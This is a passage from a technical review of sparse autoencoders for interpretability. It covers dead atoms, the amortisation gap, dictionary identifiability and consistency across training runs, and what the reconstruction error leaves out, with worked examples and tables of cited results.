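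This encoder is slower because its rounds must run one after another. It also never removes an atom once selected. Costa and colleagues also report that the residual shrinks until only the part outside the span of the atoms remains. This result requires the classical rule, which selects by absolute value and allows negative coefficients. Their printed algorithm instead selects the largest signed value and can get stuck. With the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and the activation $(2,2)$, it stops improving after two rounds with a residual of $(0,-0.24)$, although the atoms span the whole plane.

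The one-pass SAEs in this comparison also learned an atom close to $-b$, which cancels the offset. It was the most frequently active atom in the ReLU and JumpReLU versions. Such an atom probably represents a quirk of the model rather than a property of handwritten digits.

### Atoms that never fire

An atom is *dead* if its coefficient is zero for every activation in the data. The reconstruction then does not depend on the atom's weights, so their gradient is zero and ordinary training cannot revive it.

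*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a small example of training getting stuck in this way. Two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, occur one at a time, and a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ has two atoms. The first atom has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and decoder weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the second atom's weights are all zero. The autoencoder reconstructs both features as $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, for a total squared error of 1, although aligning one atom with each feature would reduce the error to 0.

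All the gradients are zero at this point, and no small change to the weights can reduce the error. The second atom stays off because only the largest pre-activation is kept, and one atom cannot bring the error below 1.

One remedy is *resampling*, which resets dead atoms to new directions during training. In the example, this works if the new atom responds to one of the features more strongly than the first atom does. Gao and colleagues (2024) instead add a loss term that trains some of the dead atoms to reconstruct as well. Neither remedy removes the problem entirely. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) resampled every 15,000 steps while training an SAE with 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 Small, and 11% of the atoms were still dead at the end.

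### The amortisation gap

If an encoder's weight rows are the triangle of atoms from above, its pre-activations for the activation $(\sqrt3,3)$ are 3, 0 and −3, and the ReLU turns these into the code $(3,0,0)$. This code omits the second atom, which orthogonal matching pursuit finds in two rounds. The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the codes that one trained function produces and the best codes that a separate search for each activation could find.

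O'Neill and colleagues prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no choice of encoder weights can close this gap completely. They assume more atoms than dimensions ($m > d$) and allow every code with up to $k$ active atoms, where $k$ is at least 2. They also assume that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so that a sparse search could recover the codes. The argument is about the matrix $P = WD$, which turns a true code into pre-activations:

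1. If only atom $j$ is active, with coefficient 1, the encoder must return 1 for it. Therefore $P_{jj} = 1$.
2. If atoms $i$ and $j$ are both active with coefficient 1, the pre-activation of atom $i$ is $P_{ii} + P_{ij}$. This must also be 1, so $P_{ij} = 0$.
3. $P$ is therefore the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But the rank of $WD$ is at most $d$, which is smaller than $m$.

Their proof is for a ReLU encoder without biases, and they leave TopK and JumpReLU to future work. The three steps above also apply to TopK and JumpReLU, because each function either leaves a pre-activation unchanged or sets it to zero. Biases do not help when coefficients vary in size, because the first step must then hold for every size, which forces the bias to be zero.

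The theorem rules out exact recovery of *every* sparse code but does not give the size of the gap, so an encoder might still find the right atoms and get their coefficients only slightly wrong. Suppose the encoder's weight rows are the atoms, no two atoms have an absolute inner product above $\mu$, and $k$ atoms are active with coefficient 1. The pre-activation of an active atom is then at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, and that of an inactive atom is at most $k\mu$. TopK therefore selects the right atoms whenever $(2k-1)\mu < 1$.

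With 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.041, so this guarantee holds for at most 12 active atoms even with the best possible dictionary. For most sets of atoms, the overlaps partly cancel, so the encoder can do better than this bound suggests.

Earlier positive results about autoencoders rely on this difference between typical and worst cases. Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) assumed that the codes are random and that the weights start close to the true dictionary. Under those conditions, a one-pass encoder finds the right atoms with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are compatible with their theorem because the codes on which the encoder fails can be rare.

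Searching for a code by sparse optimisation can also require fewer dimensions than reading it with a linear map. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Garg and colleagues (2026) that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as $k^2$ for one fixed linear map to read every code with $k$ active atoms within a fixed tolerance. With a suitable dictionary, sparse optimisation needs only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. An SAE encoder applies a nonlinear function after a linear map, and the number of dimensions it needs depends on that function and on the distribution of the codes.

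The theorem does not apply to encoders with more layers or to iterative ones. Another option, *inference-time optimisation*, keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the encoder with a solver. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small:

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average L0 | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (ordinary SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | 11% |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% |
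| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | None |

The extra layer reduced both the error and the L0 but produced more dead atoms. The solver had the highest error but used about half as many atoms, and its L0 counts only coefficients above $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues also did not optimise the solver for this scale. For these reasons, the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the one-pass encoder loses on real activations.

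### Which dictionaries minimise the loss

Even with perfect codes, the dictionary with the lowest loss may not contain the network's features. Suppose a network has four features in two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and an SAE has four unit-length atoms along the diagonals. If its ReLU encoder has these atoms as weight rows and zero biases, the SAE reconstructs every activation in the plane exactly, so the reconstruction loss is zero even though none of the atoms is a feature. For example, the SAE reconstructs $(1,0)$ as $1/\sqrt2$ times the atom $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ plus $1/\sqrt2$ times the atom $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

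A sparsity constraint rules out this dictionary only if the constraint is strict enough. TopK with $k=1$ rules it out, but TopK with $k=2$ does not. An L1 penalty also disfavors it, because the coefficients for a single feature sum to 1.41 instead of 1. Tang and colleagues prove a more general result for features so sparse that they almost always occur alone. Their approximate reconstruction loss is zero whenever the autoencoder correctly reconstructs each feature by itself, and many dictionaries can do that.

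Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when the true features minimise the reconstruction loss. Their SAE has no biases or L1 penalty, and the rows of its encoder weight matrix are the atoms. Each feature is zero with probability $S$. They conclude that full recovery requires $S$ to approach 1, so that almost every activation contains at most one feature. They report that in that limit the true dictionary is optimal, and is the only optimum if the number of atoms equals the number of features.

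They illustrate the failure at ordinary sparsity with the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The true code $(0.5, 1, 0.8)$ gives the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the encoder returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The reconstruction is exact because the second and third coefficients are each 0.8 too low, and these errors cancel. No encoder could do better on this activation, since both codes produce it.

Their second example uses the triangle. With all values scaled up by ten, the true code is $(7,5,3)$ and the encoder returns $(3,0,0)$. The difference has two causes. The three atoms add up to zero, so $(7,5,3)$ and $(4,2,0)$ give the same activation, and the information that distinguishes them is lost before any decoding starts. The remaining error, from $(4,2,0)$ to $(3,0,0)$, comes from the one-pass encoder, and a search would avoid it.

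The positive part of the result has limited scope because it assumes that no two features have a positive inner product. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this assumption. For a layer with 512 dimensions, the limit is 1,024 features, far fewer than the number of atoms in many SAEs.

The uniqueness claim also appears to fail for ReLU encoders. The four features along the axes meet its conditions, but the diagonal dictionary also has zero loss. The same construction contradicts the claim that the true atoms are optimal at ordinary sparsity. In the triangle example, four atoms along the positive and negative axes reconstruct everything, while the true atoms leave an error when two features are active together. This strengthens the negative conclusion, because a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one.

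Dorrell analyses the loss with the L1 penalty and assumes optimal codes, which excludes the amortisation gap. The penalty has its own bias towards atoms that represent combinations, such as "blue square", because the coefficients then have a smaller sum. With enough atoms, the optimum has a separate atom for every direction from the offset to an activation, not counting activations within $\lambda$ of the offset.

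For smaller dictionaries, Dorrell derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy. One limits the angle $\theta$ between two atoms. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their coefficients and $\bar z_2$ the average of $z_2$, and suppose that the second atom is sometimes off. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1$$

among the activations where the first atom is off. If the first atom is "dog" and the second is "poodle", $z_2$ is always 0 when "dog" is off, so the only value allowed is −1. That means $\cos\theta = 1$, and the two atoms would have to be the same. This is the reason for the rule that no optimal atom is active only when another is.

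The loss can also split one quantity into two atoms. Dorrell solves the case of data that vary along a line. When $\lambda$ is small, the optimum has one atom if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite atoms otherwise. Sun and colleagues (2025) found such pairs in SAEs trained on Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative coefficients, which suggests that the nonnegativity constraint caused them.

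### Guarantees that remain

No known training method guarantees the SAE dictionary with the lowest loss, but for a *fixed* dictionary with the L1 penalty, the best code has a simple certificate. Let $r = x - b - Dz$ be the residual. A nonnegative code $z$ is optimal exactly when

$$d_a^\top r = \lambda \ \text{ for every active atom}, \qquad d_a^\top r \le \lambda \ \text{ for every inactive atom}$$

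Testing whether an encoder's code is the best one for a given activation takes one multiplication of the residual by the dictionary.

Dorrell gives a test for the dictionary itself: a local optimum that leaves no residual longer than $\lambda$ is a global optimum. This holds because the problem can be rewritten as a convex one when the dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ atoms for $N$ activations, and any dictionary can reach that size by adding dead atoms, which don't change its loss. For a million activations, this is about $5 \times 10^{11}$ atoms, but the test does not require constructing them.

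However, the certificate for codes implies that almost no useful dictionary can pass the test. An active atom has length 1 and satisfies $d_a^\top r = \lambda$, so the residual has length at least $\lambda$, with equality only if it points along that atom. An activation with two different active atoms therefore has a residual longer than $\lambda$. This means the test can certify only dictionaries that use at most one atom per activation, which amounts to sorting the activations by direction. For any other dictionary, adding an atom would lower the loss. Such a dictionary might still be the best of its size, but the test cannot establish this.

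Checking necessary conditions can at least show that a dictionary is not optimal. Dorrell checked the angle condition on an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. On its training text, none of the 14 million pairs formed from about 3,700 sufficiently active atoms violated the condition. Some pairs violated it when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The dictionary could therefore be locally optimal for its training text, but not for those other kinds of text.

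Chen and colleagues present what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm with a proof of feature recovery. The algorithm adjusts each atom's bias during training so that the atom is active neither too often nor too rarely, which controls sparsity without an L1 penalty and helps prevent dead atoms. They prove that it recovers all the features if the activations are sparse nonnegative combinations of features drawn from their statistical model and several further conditions hold.

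They also trained a modified version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The modified version matched the best methods they tested on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and found more consistent atoms from run to run than TopK did. These results do not test the proof's assumptions, because nobody knows which features Qwen uses or how they are distributed.

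## Whether repeated training yields the same dictionary

Researchers can check a dictionary without a list of the network's true features by training it again from a different random starting point, or *seed*. If the activations determine the dictionary and training reliably finds it, both runs must produce the same atoms, possibly in a different order. If the atoms differ, either the activations don't determine a single dictionary or training didn't always find the best one. In both cases, at least one run's atoms are not the unique decomposition.

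Dictionaries from different training runs can cover the true features well and still differ from each other. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 atoms. The best matches for the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more atoms than features, several atoms can fit one feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones.

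Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two runs can share a bias. An L1 penalty that favours one "blue square" atom over separate "blue" and "square" atoms does so in every run. Runs can also share a bias by accident. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed. An earlier study's success in matching atoms between adjacent layers in that collection probably depended on the shared seed.

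Repeated training does not automatically yield the same dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that few atoms recurred between runs when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, whereas many recurred on the trained GPT-2. Automatically written explanations could score well on both networks, so those scores would not have distinguished the random network from the trained one.

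### Measuring agreement

Atom 7 in one dictionary may correspond to atom 3,012 in another, so the atoms need matching first. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, without trying every permutation. The usual similarity is the cosine of the angle between two atoms, and its average over the matched pairs is the *mean matched cosine*:

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\cos\big(d_a,\,d'_{\pi(a)}\big)$$

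Some researchers instead count the atoms whose cosine similarity with their match is at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45°. Others compare each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several atoms can share a match.

These choices can matter a lot. Suppose one run finds atoms at 0°, 20° and 90° in a plane, and another finds atoms at 10°, 80° and 150°.

| Comparison | Average cosine | Atoms at 0.7 or above |
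|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.98 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 0.66 | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one, ignoring sign | 0.95 | 3 of 3 |

Ignoring the sign makes sense if coefficients may be negative. Song and colleagues also ignore it for SAEs with nonnegative codes, where opposite atoms are not interchangeable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, for trained dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching identified almost the same set of matched atoms.

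A separate measure, the *support overlap*, compares the codes that two runs give the same activation. After the atoms are matched, it is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active atoms and the two share 20 of them, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.

### How much of a dictionary recurs

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data in identical order. They counted an atom as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that standard, two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's atoms had no partner in any of the other eight.

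Some of the unshared atoms looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted its activity well, but its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single run therefore probably misses interpretable directions that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than an exhaustive list of the network's features.

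Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report consistency routinely and that high consistency is attainable, citing a mean matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. In vision, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured only 0.54 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things in different settings:

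| | Activations | Atoms | Measure | Result for TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Share at 0.7, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Share at 0.7, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share at 0.7, decoder only | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean matched cosine | 0.80 |
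| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Mean matched cosine | 0.54 |

A mean cosine of 0.80 could come from 60% perfect matches and 40% with a cosine of 0.5, so it does not imply that 80% of the atoms recur. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept those with the highest agreement, so their result fairly shows what is attainable but is weak evidence about a typical SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls with more atoms or more active atoms, and rises with longer training.

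The studies do disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs and L1 worse, while Paulo and Belrose found L1 more consistent than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues also favored L1 on consistency, using SAEs with about 60 active atoms per activation. In their L1 version, 81% of atoms recurred in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK, though L1 explained less variance (0.83 against 0.89). The conflict may come from training details, since the L1 dictionaries of Song and colleagues contained many rarely active atoms, which lowered their average consistency.

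Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK to be consistent, but it is weaker than their measurements. It relies on an encoder that can recover every code with $k$ active atoms from the activation it decodes to. The amortisation-gap theorem of O'Neill and colleagues shows that no single-pass encoder can do this for an overcomplete dictionary. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapt also assumes $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ activations, which is about $4 \times 10^{194}$ for a dictionary of $m = 4{,}096$ atoms with $k = 40$ active.

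Longer training does not make every atom recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 TopK runs and found that about 10% of atoms recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. When they extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of these unstable atoms fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable atoms matter less to the network on average. They are active less often, and removing them affected reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms did. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many of them are alternative descriptions of the same region of activation space. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably. Atoms for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs partly agreed on the plane.

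On GPT-2, the directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also closely approximated those spanned by other runs' unstable atoms. But the effective dimension of these atoms was about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, so considerable overlap would be hard to avoid. The result makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it accounts for every unstable atom.

### Anchoring the atoms to the data

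Fel and colleagues make dictionaries more consistent by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of activations, a design they call an *archetypal SAE*. Since there are too many activations to average over, the method first replaces them with 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance from such an average.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the mean matched cosine from 0.54 to 0.93 while explaining almost the same variance as TopK (89.3% against 89.5%). Semi-NMF was just as consistent but explained only 67.4% of the variance.

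This agreement is impressive, but some of it may come from the constraint itself. The published pseudocode starts each atom at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. The archetypal atoms also resemble one another more than TopK atoms do. Their reported stable rank implies that about 17% of their total squared length lies along one direction, compared with under 1% for TopK. If two runs share that direction, even poorly matched atoms score above zero.

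The constraint can also make repeated training yield the same wrong dictionary. Suppose again that the true features are the two coordinates and the data contain only $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and mixtures of them. A strict archetypal dictionary with two atoms can fit these data exactly only by using $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Every run that fits the data exactly would therefore produce these same two atoms, neither of which is a true feature.

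### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Even complete agreement on the atoms leaves the codes open. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a construction that works in two dimensions. Take the atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, allow two of them to be active, and encode the activation $(1.4,1.4)$:

$$1.4\,(1,0) + 1.4\,(0,1) \;=\; (0.8,0.6) + (0.6,0.8) \;=\; (1.4,\,1.4)$$

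Two SAEs could have identical dictionaries but share no active atoms on this activation. Each code reconstructs the activation exactly with two atoms, so a TopK loss is the same for both.

The theorem extends this to any $k \ge 2$ up to the number of dimensions. It gives a dictionary of at least $k+2$ unit-length atoms for which every continuous encoder has the same reconstruction error as some other encoder. If the reconstructions extend into the plane of the four special atoms, the two encoders use different supports on some input. The dictionary is deliberately bad, with all its atoms in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the second encoder may need negative coefficients. So the theorem shows that a stable dictionary is not enough in general, but trained dictionaries may behave much better.

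### An isometry condition on observed supports

The restricted isometry property would exclude such dictionaries, but checking it for every possible support is NP-hard. Nelson and colleagues require the same inequality only for the supports that occur. If $S$ is the union of the supports of two drawn activations, then $\lVert Dz\rVert^2 / \lVert z\rVert^2$ must be within $\delta$ of 1 for every nonzero $z$ whose nonzero entries lie in $S$. They call this the *approximate restricted isometry property*. If both supports in the four-atom example occur, the condition fails for any $\delta < 1$, because the dictionary maps the code $(1.4, 1.4, -1, -1)$, whose nonzero entries lie in their union, to zero.

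To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they compute a score for a set $S$ of unit-length atoms:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{a,b\in S\\ a\neq b}} (d_a^\top d_b)^2$$

This equals the average squared deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$, where $D_S$ contains the atoms in $S$. Sampling every pair of activations would take too long, so they choose the $2k$ atoms with the largest pre-activations for a single activation. This tends to pick sets that overlap strongly. They also use the score as a training penalty.

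The score is an average, whereas $\delta$ depends on the worst eigenvalue. If a set of 80 atoms scores 0.114, the average for one of the paper's SAEs, its $\delta$ could be from about 0.34 to 3. The theorem requires $\delta$ to be below 1. Computing the eigenvalues of each 80-by-80 matrix would show whether this holds for the sets tried, but not for all the unions that occur.

### The near-identifiability theorem

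Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if four main conditions hold:

- Both satisfy the approximate isometry condition with $\delta < 1$.
- For every atom, the data include two supports that have only that atom in common.
- The codes on each support vary enough in all $k$ directions. A number $\zeta > 0$ measures how much.
- Activations have bounded length, and no reconstruction error exceeds a small limit $\varepsilon$.

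The distance between matched atoms is then at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

and a similar bound applies to the codes. Both shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$ if everything else stays fixed.

The proof first matches supports and then atoms. If $k$ activations share one support in the first SAE and one support in the second, and their codes point in sufficiently different directions, then the subspaces spanned by the two supports must nearly coincide, because both SAEs reconstruct these activations closely. If two supports in the first SAE share only atom $a$, their counterparts in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, which is the match for $a$. Once the atoms match, the isometry condition implies that the codes match too.

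Nested features break the second condition, because any two supports that contain "poodle" also share "dog".

Current SAEs have errors far above the theorem's limit. For unit-length activations with 40 active atoms, the proof requires every error to be below about 0.7% of the activation's length, even with $\delta = 0$ and the largest possible $\zeta$. The most accurate SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of about 38%. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these SAEs, though it does identify properties worth improving.

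### What the Lean check covers

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proofs with help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. They used *Lean*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The formalisation showed that their original assumption about varied codes was too weak.

That assumption required $k$ sufficiently different codes on each support of the first SAE, but the proof compares activations that also share a support in the second SAE. Suppose that $k=2$ and the codes on one support cluster around $(1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,1)$. Together the clusters cover both directions. But if the second SAE uses a different support for each cluster, the codes of activations that share a support in both SAEs do not cover both directions, so the proof cannot match the planes.

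The new assumption requires the codes on each support to fill a region of positive volume. The second SAE has finitely many supports, so at least one must account for a part of that region with positive volume, and such a part always contains $k$ sufficiently different codes. This repairs the proof, but for 40 active atoms and unit-length activations, the $\zeta$ it guarantees is below $10^{-30}$, and the permitted error shrinks in proportion.

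Lean checks the matching of supports, atoms and codes, the explicit bounds, and a version of the impossibility theorem without probabilities. Formalizing the proofs showed that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary for the explicit bounds. However, the volume argument that repairs the gap is still an ordinary written proof, and the formal version assumes a modified form of its conclusion. Lean also can't confirm that the formal statements mean the same as the paper's theorems, so Nelson and colleagues include a guide to help readers compare them. A proof in Lean doesn't show that any trained SAE meets the assumptions.

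### Agreement on real activations

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 atoms and 40 active. *AbsTopK*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one atom can replace two that point in opposite directions. The third design adds the isometry penalty, and the fourth also replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step one. The last column shows the overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit, rather than the encoder, finds the codes.

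| Design | Squared error | Isometry score | Mean matched cosine | Support overlap | Overlap with pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The TopK dictionaries look fairly similar, but an overlap of 0.398 means two runs agree on only about 23 of the 40 active atoms. AbsTopK raises this to about 31, with a slightly larger error. The penalty brings the isometry score close to the 0.10 expected of random directions. It makes the pursuit codes more consistent but the encoder's codes less consistent, whereas on DINOv2 it made both more consistent.

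The five-step encoder has the lowest error but the lowest agreement on atoms and supports. Its codes still differ less in size between runs than TopK's, which suggests that many of the mismatched atoms have small coefficients. On synthetic data from a random sparse dictionary, the same design was almost perfectly consistent, with a mean matched cosine of 0.999 and a support overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to optimisation. Another possibility is that real activations do not come from a sparse dictionary of this size.

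In every row, pursuit gives codes that are less consistent across runs than the encoder's. If the codes depended only on the dictionaries, pursuit should be at least as consistent. Some of the encoders' consistency may therefore come from their shared design and training.

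## What the reconstruction leaves out

Explained variance measures how large a dictionary's residual is, but not how much the network depends on what is missing.

### The cost in predictions

The usual score for a language model's predictions is *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. Researchers run the network with the reconstruction in place of the activation and record how much the cross-entropy rises. A rise of 0.5 means the correct tokens keep, on geometric average, about 61% of their former probability.

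Average cross-entropy can hide changes that cancel. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at one position and rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at another, the average stays the same, although the model's predictions have changed at both. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) therefore also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full probability distributions at each position and would detect both changes.

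A raw rise in loss is hard to judge, so many papers report the *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

The score compares the network's loss when the activation is replaced with zeros, when it is replaced with the reconstruction, and when it is left unchanged. If these losses are 12, 2.5 and 2, the score is (12 − 2.5)/(12 − 2), or 95%.

The 95% score sounds excellent mainly because setting the residual stream to zero is so disruptive. Suppose that predicting every token from its overall frequency, without looking at the text, gives a loss of 7. A substitute activation that reduced the network to those predictions would still score 50%. If the baseline is 7 instead of 12, the loss with zeros, the reconstruction's score drops from 95% to 90%.

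Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the amount of training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss as the network running on reconstructed activations. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million atoms and reconstructed activations of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. But GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

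This conversion can exaggerate in the other direction, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has only about 12% more reducible loss. Neither figure shows which predictions got worse. The experiment also replaced activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, on passages of 64 tokens.

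Gao and colleagues found that the rise in loss closely follows squared error when only the number of atoms changes. This relation does not hold across designs. On GPT-2 Small, TopK autoencoders gave a lower loss than other designs with the same squared error.

### A floor under the error

More atoms reduce the residual, but perhaps not to zero. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders has a term that does not depend on the number of atoms. For $k$ active atoms, it puts the unexplained share of the variance at no less than

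$$e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

With $k = 128$ active atoms, the error floor is about 0.18. For 16 million atoms, the total error under the formula is about 0.23, so about three-quarters of it would remain however large the dictionary became. The floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and the formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

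### What the residual consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the residuals of 329 public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. A regression on the activation alone could usually predict 70–95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. Regressions were less accurate at predicting the residual vector itself, explaining between 15% and 72% of its variance, and typically about half.

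A feature missing from the dictionary would make the residual predictable from the activation. If the features are three perpendicular directions and the dictionary lacks the third, the residual is the activation's component along that direction, which is a linear function of the activation.

The errors that an autoencoder itself introduces are not always linear in the activation. For example, a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ and one atom along each axis of a plane keeps only the larger coefficient. It reconstructs activations on either axis exactly, so a linear map that predicts the residual correctly on both axes must be zero on the whole plane. But the activation $(5,3)$ leaves the residual $(0,3)$, which that map would miss.

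Shrinkage could also make residuals linearly predictable, since a reconstruction that is always 10% too short leaves a residual of one-tenth of the activation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short. But if shrinkage alone explained the predictability, the predicted residual would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

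Engels and colleagues divide the residual into three parts:

| Part | How they estimate it | Effect of adding atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The linearly predictable part that larger dictionaries remove | Shrinks |
| Linear error | The linearly predictable part that remains when they extrapolate to very large dictionaries | Little or none |
| Nonlinear error | The part that the regression cannot predict | Roughly constant in middle layers at a fixed L0 |

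If these trends continue, enlarging the dictionary will reduce only the error from features it lacks. Allowing more active atoms reduces the nonlinear error but makes the codes less sparse.

A better encoder does not help much either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a greedy search that used the same number of active atoms. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The one-pass encoder therefore seems to account for only a small part of the residual in these autoencoders, although a greedy search may also miss the best codes.

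The evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual differ in kind is modest. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of one residual. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms were about five percentage points less interpretable. Because more than half of the linear part's variance remained unexplained, this result is weak evidence that the linear part consists mostly of missing features.

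Another test of the split used artificial data, in which reconstructions stood in for activations, some of the atoms were hidden, and known amounts of noise were added. The estimates followed the noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work as expected when the data was built from random directions instead of trained atoms. The split therefore depends on how the true features are arranged, which nobody knows for a real network.

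Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part is not just noise that the network ignores.

The inputs that are hard to reconstruct also stay much the same as dictionaries grow. Multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger autoencoder's errors well. A larger dictionary will therefore probably help only modestly with reading the activations on a badly reconstructed passage.

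### Error nodes in feature circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Atoms alone do not add up to the network's activations, so a circuit made only of atoms describes a slightly different network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore treated each residual as a component too, called an *error node*. In their autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the residuals accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

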